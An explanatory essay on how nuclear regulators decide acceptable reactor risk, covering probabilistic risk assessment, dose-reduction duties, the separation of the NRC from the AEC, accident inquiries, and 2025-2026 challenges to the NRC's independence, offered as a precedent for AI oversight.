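# Who decides how much reactor risk is acceptable: independent nuclear regulators and the precedent for AI

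## What a regulator accepts when it licenses a reactor

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water into steam that drives turbines. A company needs a licence from a public authority, the regulator, to build or run a reactor. The regulator examines the design, attaches conditions to the licence and inspects the plant for as long as it operates. In the United States the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the mid-1970s. In Britain it was for decades the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear inspectorate assessed the designs.

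Engineers cannot build a reactor with no chance of a serious accident. A licence therefore exposes people near the plant, and some far from it, to a small chance of disaster, and few of them have had any say. Regulators usually state that chance per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

### How a reactor accident reaches the public

Fission leaves intensely radioactive material in the fuel. In most designs, three barriers hold it in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit, and a containment building of concrete and steel.

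The usual route past these barriers begins with a loss of cooling. A reactor can stop fission within seconds, but material in the fuel keeps giving off heat as it decays, so water must carry the heat away long after shutdown. If pumps, pipes or power supplies fail, the fuel heats up. At a high enough temperature, its metal cladding starts to oxidise, which produces more heat, until radioactive substances escape from the fuel. Engineers call this core damage when it happens in a reactor. An NRC staff analysis, *Consequence Assessment from Zirconium Fire* (2000), traces these steps for used fuel in storage pools and adds that fuel inside a reactor can reach the same point much sooner because it gives off more heat.

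Core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in 1979, part of the core melted but the containment held. The public is in danger if the containment also fails or is bypassed, and the wind carries the release over populated areas. The harm then depends on the radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). According to HSE's guide for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a person who receives 5,000 mSv in a short time will probably die within weeks. Smaller doses raise the chance of a fatal cancer decades later by about 5 in 100,000 per millisievert. Most of the deaths from a large release would come from these later cancers, which would be spread through a large population and impossible to tell apart from other cancers.

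Designers cannot rule out an accident altogether. They can install two pumps where one would do (redundancy), but both will share any design fault. They can install two pumps of different design (diversity), which helps a good deal with simple devices but less with complicated ones, because in experiments with software, separate teams working on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. People also defeat the systems meant to protect them. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and suspended the emergency cooling, and in 1986 the staff at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, disabled one safety device after another so that they could run a test. Earthquakes can also exceed what a plant is designed for, since British inspectors required a modern plant to withstand only those with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000. HSE conceded that nobody can be completely certain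 that nothing has been overlooked.

### Designing against a list of accidents

For the first two decades of nuclear power, engineers drew up a fixed list of "design-basis accidents", such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and showed on pessimistic assumptions that the plant's safety systems would cope with each. Regulators judged safety by this approach, which practitioners call deterministic, without relying on a calculated chance of disaster. It rested on defence in depth, the practice of placing several independent layers of protection between the fuel and the public, so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster. The NRC's *Defense in Depth* traces the name to the deep trench systems of the First World War.

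One advantage of the method is that it works without failure statistics, which hardly existed in the 1950s. In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what would happen if every layer failed at once. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) gives its worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Work on an update in the mid-1960s included two calculations. One showed that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation, and the other put it at most once in 100 million years. The AEC's regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

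The weakness of a list of accidents is that it leaves open what happens in accidents that aren't on it. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* acknowledges that regulators who found a plant free of "undue risk" had accepted some remaining risk without measuring it. This mattered less while they could believe that containment would hold in every case. In 1966, however, AEC advisers reviewing two large new reactors recognised that a melting core might break through the vessel and then the containment. Wellock quotes Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that the industry could no longer call a catastrophe impossible and had to argue that it was improbable enough. To make that argument, the industry needed an estimate of how probable a catastrophe was.

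### Calculating the chance: a small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates how often a plant will suffer accidents, and with what consequences, from the failure rates of its parts and operators. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first PRA of a whole power plant. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the calculation into three levels: the frequency of core damage, the frequency and size of releases, and the harm to people and land.

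The analyst starts from an "initiating event", something that disrupts normal operation, and asks which systems must then respond and how often each would fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant loses its main supply of cooling water once in 10 years. An emergency supply starts automatically but fails once in 100 demands. The operators can then connect a backup, but once in 20 attempts they don't manage it in time. In that case the core is damaged, and the containment then fails one time in 10. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each branch gives the yearly frequency of each outcome.

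| What happens after the loss of cooling water | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency supply works | 0.099 | Safe shutdown |
| Emergency supply fails, backup works | 0.00095 | Safe shutdown |
| Both fail, containment holds | 0.000045 | Core damage, little release |
| Both fail, containment fails | 0.000005 | Core damage and large release |

The last two rows add up to 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. A real assessment repeats this calculation for every initiating event the analysts can think of. If a loss of outside electricity and a broken pipe each add 1 in 40,000, the plant's core damage frequency, which is the sum over all the sequences, is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If containment fails in a tenth of those cases, the frequency of a large release is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. According to the reference page *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the NRC uses 1 in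 10,000 as its benchmark for core damage and 1 in 100,000 as its benchmark for large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. A country with 100 reactors that each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 would have one damaged core a century on average.

Analysts calculate the figure of 1 in 100 for the emergency supply separately, by drawing a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the valves, motors and cables that could cause it. Bell Labs devised the technique in 1962 for the American missile programme.

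Multiplying the branch probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the analyst has missed that the emergency supply and the backup share an electrical connection, which fails once in 1,000 demands. Including it raises the calculated chance of losing both from 1 in 2,000 to about 3 in 2,000 and doubles the plant's core damage frequency to 1 in 5,000. Much of PRA's practical value comes from finding such links. HSE describes an assessor who first insists on a second emergency pump, then notices that one power failure would stop both, and so asks for one electric pump and one steam-driven pump.

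HSE also warned against reading the results literally. It said a calculated chance of one in a million meant about a hundred times less likely than the dangers people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident in a given year. Even that much confidence in the calculations is disputed.

### Individual and societal risk

A release frequency doesn't measure harm to people, so regulators use two measures of that harm, and a plant can do well on one and badly on the other. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the plant kills a given person in a stated place, typically a neighbour close to the fence. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that harm many people at once, measured by their frequency and the number harmed.

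A hypothetical regulator might apply two tests to a reactor. The reactor may not expose anyone living nearby to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000, and accidents that kill 100 or more people may not happen more often than once in a million years.

The first plant is in a remote area, with 20 people living beside it. On average, it has one accident every 10,000 years, which gives each of them a 50% chance of dying. Each neighbour's risk of death is therefore 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the individual limit. The plant still passes the societal test, which counts only accidents that kill at least 100 people, because so few people live nearby.

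The second plant stands near a city of two million. It has an accident once in 100,000 years that gives every inhabitant 20 mSv, about what a person in Britain receives from natural sources in ten years. On HSE's figures, that dose adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of a fatal cancer. Each inhabitant's yearly risk of death from the plant is therefore 1 in 100 million, a thousandth of the limit. But the accident would kill about 2,000 people, and it is ten times more frequent than the societal test allows.

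Choosing a measure of risk therefore means choosing whom to protect and from what. Adams and Stone, of Britain's state electricity company, proposed in 1967 to leave out societal risk and judge sites by individual risk alone, arguing that nobody could predict total casualties well enough to distinguish one site from another. HSE held that society also needs some measure of the whole harm, because a large accident can do more than injure particular people. It can also ruin land, disrupt political life and spread fear far away. HSE wrote that one could in principle price all this harm, multiply it by the probability of the accident and compare the total with the benefits of the electricity. But there was no agreed way to do the pricing, so HSE used a rougher measure, the chance of an accident that kills some given number of people.

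### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority made the best-known early attempt to combine the size and frequency of accidents in one rule. Farmer disliked the arbitrariness of design-basis accidents and, at an international symposium in 1967, proposed examining the whole range of possible accidents and assigning each a probability. Farmer's graph plotted the frequency of accidents against the size of the release, measured in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. A sloping line marked the highest acceptable frequency for each size. An accident below the line was tolerable, and one above it required a change in the design. Farmer also suggested an overall ceiling of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, by Griesmeyer and Okrent, gives the fullest summary of the proposal.

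The value judgement is in the slope, which sets how much rarer a larger release must be. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 would require a release 100 times larger to be 100 times rarer, so every accident on the line would contribute equally to the average harm. Farmer chose −1.5, which required a release 100 times larger to be 1,000 times rarer. Wellock attributes this choice to a belief that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers returned the slope to −1, which removes the extra weight on large accidents.

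Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor conforming to Farmer's line would pose to any member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. But the line measures a release in curies, and the same release kills more people beside a city than on an empty coast. The line by itself does not distinguish between the two sites or account for ruined property. Judging accidents one at a time is also a problem, because a plant might have a great many possible accidents, each just below the line.

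### Limits, goals and duties to do better

The legal force of a number such as Farmer's depends on whether it is a limit or a goal. An operator may not exceed a limit, even if compliance, in HSE's words, "would put the employer out of business". Regulators want plants to meet a goal, but a plant that misses it may still be lawful. The NRC's advisory committee paired the two when it drafted trial safety goals in 1980, with an upper figure beyond which a plant was unacceptable and a lower one to aim for. Its goal for large-scale fuel melting was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A third device, the duty to reduce risk further wherever that is reasonable, has no fixed number.

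In radiation protection this duty is called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Legal limits cap the dose a worker or neighbour may receive, and ALARA obliges the operator to keep reducing doses below the cap. It rests on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer, so even a dose just within the limit is worth reducing. The American regulator, the NRC, has proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach" that requires more precautions as doses near the limits, which would not change (McDermott, July 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change removed ambiguity and did not lower the bar. Pappas pointed out that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now (2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).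 The NRC had not yet made the plan final in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

The British counterpart, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), covers industrial risks of every kind, including the risk of accidents. Holmes, in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, describes the test the courts developed, which weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An operator must take a precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a precaution can be compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the harm it prevents. HSE expected operators to spend proportionately more the closer a risk came to the limit, and it asked for nothing further when the risk was very low.

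A plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 would meet a hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 but miss a goal of 1 in 100,000. Whether it satisfies the duty depends on whether there is a cheap improvement the operator has not made, which can't be determined from either number.

### The question of authority

PRA can estimate how often a core will melt but cannot determine what frequency is acceptable, as most of the people who developed these methods acknowledged. Griesmeyer and Okrent observed that in American practice, politicians and investors decide to build a plant and a regulator later decides how safe it must be, perhaps without the power to favour another source of electricity. It may then be nobody's job to weigh the risk against the benefit. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable, that they are entitled to good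 technical advice, and that society should settle the matter through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

Countries have differed over who should make this decision. The US Congress relied on an expert commission, under a statute that requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. In Britain, the regulator published its proposed limits and invited public comment. British governments also held public inquiries into individual plants, where objectors could contest the evidence before an inspector. In Germany, the argument was over how much of the decision parliament had to make itself. Other countries held referendums on nuclear power. Some of the people at risk live outside the country that licensed the reactor. HSE admitted that its figures for Britain left out the French reactors whose accidents could reach the south of the country.

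## Separating the regulator from the promoter

Most countries that run reactors accept that nobody with a stake in building them should decide how safe they must be. The argument for this rule starts from the weakness of the evidence. The AEC's two mid-1960s calculations of how often a major accident could happen differed by a factor of 200,000. Evidence that uncertain requires judgement, and a body that wants reactors built has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. People who live near the plant can't redo the calculation, so they can only ask whether those who made the judgement stood to gain from a favourable answer.

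Supporters of separation argue that a licence from a body with a stake in the outcome has no moral authority over the people who bear the risk, even if the reactor is safe. They also expect a disinterested body to look harder for faults and to refuse more often. Only the second claim can be tested against history, and the test is difficult because a regulator can acquire a stake from its own statute, from long dealings with companies that know more than it does, or from a government that wants power stations.

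### One commission with two jobs

Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to build nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the AEC two more jobs: encouraging the new industry, and licensing its plants and protecting the public from them. Combining these jobs made some sense at the time, because almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and there was hardly an industry to regulate. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, the NRC's historians J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock quote the commissioner Willard Libby, who worried in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

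The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental type that makes more fuel than it burns, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's committee of outside safety experts reported that it had too little evidence to be confident the reactor would be safe there. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, into law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. The AEC later removed its licensing staff from the control of the general manager who ran its development programmes, but the same commissioners still supervised both.

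A court case and a public hearing in the early 1970s finally discredited the arrangement. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before making major decisions. The AEC's rules let its licensing boards ignore any environmental question that no party to the hearing had raised, and required them to accept other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them, and Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC had to rewrite its rules and review the environmental effects of dozens of plants, which delayed licences for many months. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal. He told an industry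 audience that autumn that the AEC existed to serve the public interest and would not fight the companies' political battles.

Unlike Calvert Cliffs, which was about the environment, the hearing on emergency core cooling was about the main defence against a meltdown. A melting core might break through the containment, so the public's safety depended on pumps refilling the vessel before the fuel overheated. In late 1970 and early 1971 engineers in Idaho tested this on a small model, and steam blew most of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it reached the simulated core. The model was very different from a real reactor, and nobody could say how much the result meant. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that capped the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding at 2,300°F. Objectors contested them, and the Commission opened a hearing in January 1972.

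The hearing ran into the summer of 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the computer models behind the rules. Some also complained that the AEC division in charge of safety research was underfunding it in favour of the breeder reactor, which the same division was developing. The division had a conflict of interest because it had to choose between learning more about the dangers of existing plants and building the next kind.

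In December 1973 the AEC lowered the cap to 2,200°F and tightened the calculations it required. Larger experiments at the end of the decade indicated that emergency cooling worked better than those rules assumed, so the AEC's technical judgement was less reckless than its critics had feared. But the AEC could not prove that in 1973, and few people outside the industry would take its word. It had hurt its credibility by releasing the papers from its unpublished mid-1960s accident study only after critics threatened to sue.

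### The division of 1974

President Nixon had asked Congress to split up the AEC, partly to meet this criticism and partly because he wanted an agency that would license plants faster during the energy shortage. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, abolished the AEC. In January 1975 the NRC took over licensing, inspection and rule-making. It had its own research office so that it would not depend on developers for evidence. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons, the national laboratories and reactor development, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

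Five commissioners head the NRC. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them to five-year terms, one of which expires each year. No more than three may belong to the same party, and at least three must be present for the Commission to act. Under the 1974 Act, the President may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Until 2025, this was usually read to mean that a president could change the majority as terms expired and choose which member was chairman, but could not dismiss a commissioner for reaching an unwelcome decision.

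Congress also combined oversight of nuclear power with promotion of it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, had overseen the AEC since 1946 and could write legislation itself, an unusual power for a joint committee. Most of its members championed nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several ordinary committees. Morris Udall, who chaired one of them, the House Interior Committee, was much more sceptical of the industry.

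Much stayed the same after the split. Most of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC's licensing side, and they applied the standard of "adequate protection", which was still as undefined as it had been in 1954. Since the early 1990s, Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, so its income depends on there being an industry to regulate.

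### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The accident at Three Mile Island came four years after the split. President Carter appointed a commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979, its report, *The Need for Change*, found that the NRC was so absorbed in licensing new plants that it gave too little attention to the safety of those already running. The commission saw traces of the "old promotional philosophy" in the NRC's practices and thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

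In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An NRC inspector and an engineer at the manufacturer saw the danger and tried to raise it, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC gave operators at other plants a clear warning. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor that had been running close to full power.

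Kemeny's commission put much of the blame on a conviction, shared by regulators and companies, that the plants were safe enough. That conviction may have been a legacy of the AEC, but regulators can hold it without a duty to promote nuclear power, because engineers who have spent years approving a technology are likely to trust it.

The NRC commissioned its own inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public* (1980), by Rogovin and George Frampton, described an agency that was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Rogovin's inquiry and Kemeny's both concluded that separating the regulator from the promoter had not been enough. They traced the trouble partly to the five-member structure, which left nobody clearly responsible, and recommended a single administrator. Kemeny's commission wanted this person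 to serve at the President's pleasure, which would have given the President more control over the agency. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power over the staff.

The NRC faced another test a generation later, at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2001, cracks turned up at similar plants in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected to the cost of an early shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. When workers finally examined the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through some six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to contain the reactor's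 pressure, was still holding it in.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that December that the staff had decided to wait largely to save FirstEnergy money. The inspector general thought the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting, when the law required reasonable assurance of safety. The chairman, Richard Meserve, disagreed, saying the staff had decided on safety grounds. Even on Meserve's account, though, the regulator had been wrong about the condition of a reactor on which its own staff had been ready to act. For 27 years the agency had had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it still dealt every day with an owner who could calculate the cost of each week of shutdown, when nobody could estimate the cost of the cavity.

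### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety made this separation an international obligation. Article 8 requires each member state to give its regulator adequate authority, competence and resources, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The treaty has no penalties, but members report on themselves and review one another's reports.

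Japan joined at the start but kept its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also in charge of expanding nuclear power. Officials could move between the two sides during their careers. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged the safety agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy department and suggested only that the law might make this clearer. Four years later a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted.

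The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan. Its 2012 report called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The safety agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for could cut off all its power, but the agency had not made TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, when regulators were considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, they asked the operators to help write the justification for not doing so. The commission attributed these failures partly to the ministry's role in promoting nuclear power and partly to the regulators knowing far less than TEPCO about the plants they inspected. Moving a safety agency to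 another ministry would remove the conflict of roles, but its officials would still know less about the plants than the operators do.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry but not subject to its instructions. The new law also restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority has behaved differently from its predecessor. It required every reactor to meet new standards before restarting, which kept most of the fleet shut for years. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because its members could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. Japan is the best evidence that separation changes decisions, although standards also became tougher and the public was frightened, and no one can separate the effects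 of these changes from the effect of independence. The authority still came under pressure. In 2023 it voted four to one for a change that moved the 60-year limit on reactor lives into a law run by the industry ministry. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did nothing for safety, and even members who voted for it complained that the decision was rushed.

### The President's hold over the NRC since 2025

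The American arrangement has changed more since the spring of 2025 than in the previous half-century. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of expanding US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. To that end, it ordered the NRC to review all its regulations and issue final revised versions within 18 months. It also ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In the order, Trump complained that the NRC had "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard to the consequences, and told it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety.

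The order went further than Congress had, but in the same direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which President Biden signed, had already required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It is reasonable to want somebody to weigh benefit against risk, and Griesmeyer and Okrent had noticed decades earlier that this might be nobody's job in the American system. But the 1974 Act rested on the idea that the safety regulator should not be the one to do it.

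Three weeks after the order, on 13 June 2025, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had been chairman under Biden and whose term ran to 2029. It cited none of the grounds for removal listed in the 1974 Act, and Hanson called the dismissal contrary to law and long precedent. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the President may remove people who exercise executive authority on his behalf.

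The Supreme Court considered the question of removal in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose members had the same statutory protection in the same words. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that the protection violates the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who answers to the voters and must therefore be able to remove at will anyone who exercises that power. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, said the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and would leave lower courts and agencies in chaos.

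The decision concerned only the FTC, and the justices upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve the same day. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority treated issuing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, and the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The NRC makes binding rules and decides contested licences, so its commissioners' protection from dismissal would almost certainly not hold up in court, although no court has yet ruled on it. The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress can still use quorum rules, supermajority votes and the Senate's power to withhold consent from nominees, but these would slow a commission down without making its members harder to dismiss.

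The White House also reviews the NRC's rules before the public sees them, and again after the public has commented. Executive Order 14215, of February 2025, made independent agencies submit their rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit that reviews regulations, which they had not done before. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) shows that in June the office was taking an average of 66 days to review an NRC rule. By September the average was 70 days, according to a later edition (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). A proposal on fusion machines spent 211 days there, while one to speed up licences for reactors that the Energy or War Department had already authorised spent 11. These figures don't show what the office changed.

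That proposal is now a final rule. In the order, Trump had wanted the NRC to consider only new risks in such designs, not those the departments had already addressed. In July 2025 E&E News reported that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" the designs. The final rule is milder. It lets applicants cite the departments' findings as evidence that a design works, but requires them to explain any difference in design, site or hazards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the NRC says it will still evaluate each commercial project independently. Even so, the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional role, and its safety findings now have a formal place in the NRC's decisions.

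### The proposals of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC published two large proposals. The first, at 553 pages, would rewrite the rules on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. Patel thought it might be the most consequential change to licensing in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The second would remove ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, from the rules on radiation.

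The dose limit for members of the public would remain 1 mSv a year. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) notes that the limits would still rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. In its proposal, the NRC objects to how the model works below the limits, where it says ALARA has led to excessive subjectivity, overly cautious assessments and uneven enforcement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered simply clarifying that only "reasonable" measures count, but concluded that the arguments would continue.

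Under the graded approach, which sets thresholds for extra precautions, licensees could refuse a precaution on grounds of cost. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable ceiling. A rem is 10 mSv, and a person-rem is one rem to one person or an equivalent total, such as a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. If a $100,000 shield would save ten workers one rem each, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem, and the licensee could leave it out. On HSE's figure of 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each millisievert, one person-rem carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a death, so the ceiling values an averted death at about $10 million. This calculation holds only if the linear no-threshold model is correct at low doses.

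Several other provisions would allow more radiation than the present rules do. The NRC would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within a cap, and would grant exceptions to the public limits case by case. The proposed limits on doses from a plant's routine discharges are also higher, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). For some design-basis accidents, designers must currently show that a person at the site boundary would receive a dose "well within" or only a "small fraction of" a 25-rem reference value, which in the NRC's practice has meant about 6 rem and 2.5 rem. The proposal would replace both phrases with a flat 10 rem.

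Neither proposal was final in early December 2026. The public could comment on the radiation rule until 31 August, according to *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In April, AIP reported that the NRC expected to finish all 28 rules in its programme in November, the month of the President's deadline. Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) reports that by September the chairman, Ho Nieh, was saying that final rules would appear from the end of the year until well into the next. A few of the 28 rules are complete.

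| Rule | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing framework for advanced reactors (Part 53) | Final since March |
| Use of Energy and War Department reactor tests | Final, in effect from 25 November |
| Narrower reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Final rule announced 12 November |
| Licensing of microreactors (Part 57) | Proposed in May |
| Radiation protection without ALARA | Proposed in July |
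| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed in July |

The dates in the first two rows come from the NRC and the law firm Morgan Lewis. Congress wrote the advisory committee in the third row into law after the AEC overrode it in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the NRC's announcement that the committee will now concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other significant safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change.

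### Whether the NRC is still independent

The NRC's radiation proposal leaves the dose limits unchanged, and the agency defends it as making the rules clearer. Nieh argues in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that an open-ended duty to reduce exposure leaves designers guessing how much is enough, whereas clear thresholds can improve safety because engineers know what to design for. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, ABC News, 2026) quotes supporters outside the agency. The consultant Justin Friedman called ALARA a "moving target", and Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that companies would go on reducing doses anyway. They have a reason to, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

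Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the same reporter that parts of the proposal, notably the rules on emissions, could raise permissible doses while leaving them under the cap. The proposal's text supports him on this. The main dose limits stay the same, but if the linear no-threshold model is right, doses below them still cause some cancers, and ALARA required licensees to prevent those they could at reasonable cost. If the model is wrong at low doses, the NRC has a good reason to drop ALARA but also a reason to revise the limits, which it has left alone. The practical effect may still be small. The NRC estimates savings of about $9.5 million a year for the entire industry and less than $1 million for regulators, though it could not quantify everything. That is consistent with Nieh's expectation of little change at existing plants, but harder to reconcile with the agency's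 statement that a national energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence demand urgent action.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise that appeal to urgency in *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute. They argue that governments are using a supposed race for AI, and the electricity it needs, to justify dismantling nuclear safeguards that took decades of accidents and argument to build. They object to looser radiation standards, compressed deadlines, and moving safety reviews towards the energy and defence departments. They also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents, because much of the value of a safety case comes from the work engineers do to produce it. Their complaint is close to the old one against the AEC, except that the pressure to promote now comes from outside the agency.

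In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by sending its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh told Murphy that there was "no reduction in our independence". Nieh said the NRC follows the administration's general policies as other executive agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions and won't approve anything unsafe to meet a deadline. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) quotes another NRC official, who said at a meeting in March that the agency needed to be "in lockstep" with the rest of the federal government so that the public and licensees would face consistent rules.

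Nieh may well be right about how the staff decide cases today, but the 1974 protections were meant for a different situation, in which the staff find a reactor deficient and the White House wants it built. Since Hanson's dismissal, a commissioner who refuses the licence in such a case can expect to lose the job, even if no one ever makes the threat.

Defenders of presidential control make the serious point that nobody elected the commissioners. If the acceptable level of risk is chosen on the public's behalf, someone the public can vote out should answer for it. Kemeny's commission, which was critical of the industry, would also have let the President dismiss the head of the NRC. But it wanted this because it thought the NRC too lax, and it assumed the President would make the agency stricter. A president who has promised to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 could use the same power to make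 it more lenient, and voters can judge that promise only once every four years, along with every other issue.

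## "Adequate protection" and the level of safety Congress left open

The NRC's authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf comes from Congress, which set the standard of "adequate protection". On one view of delegation, that standard was enough because the legislature had only to settle questions of value, such as whether to have nuclear power and whether safety outranks profit. Specialists could then work out what the standard required of a valve or a cooling pump. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, the first American commercial plant was three years from opening, and no legislator could have written detailed rules for it.

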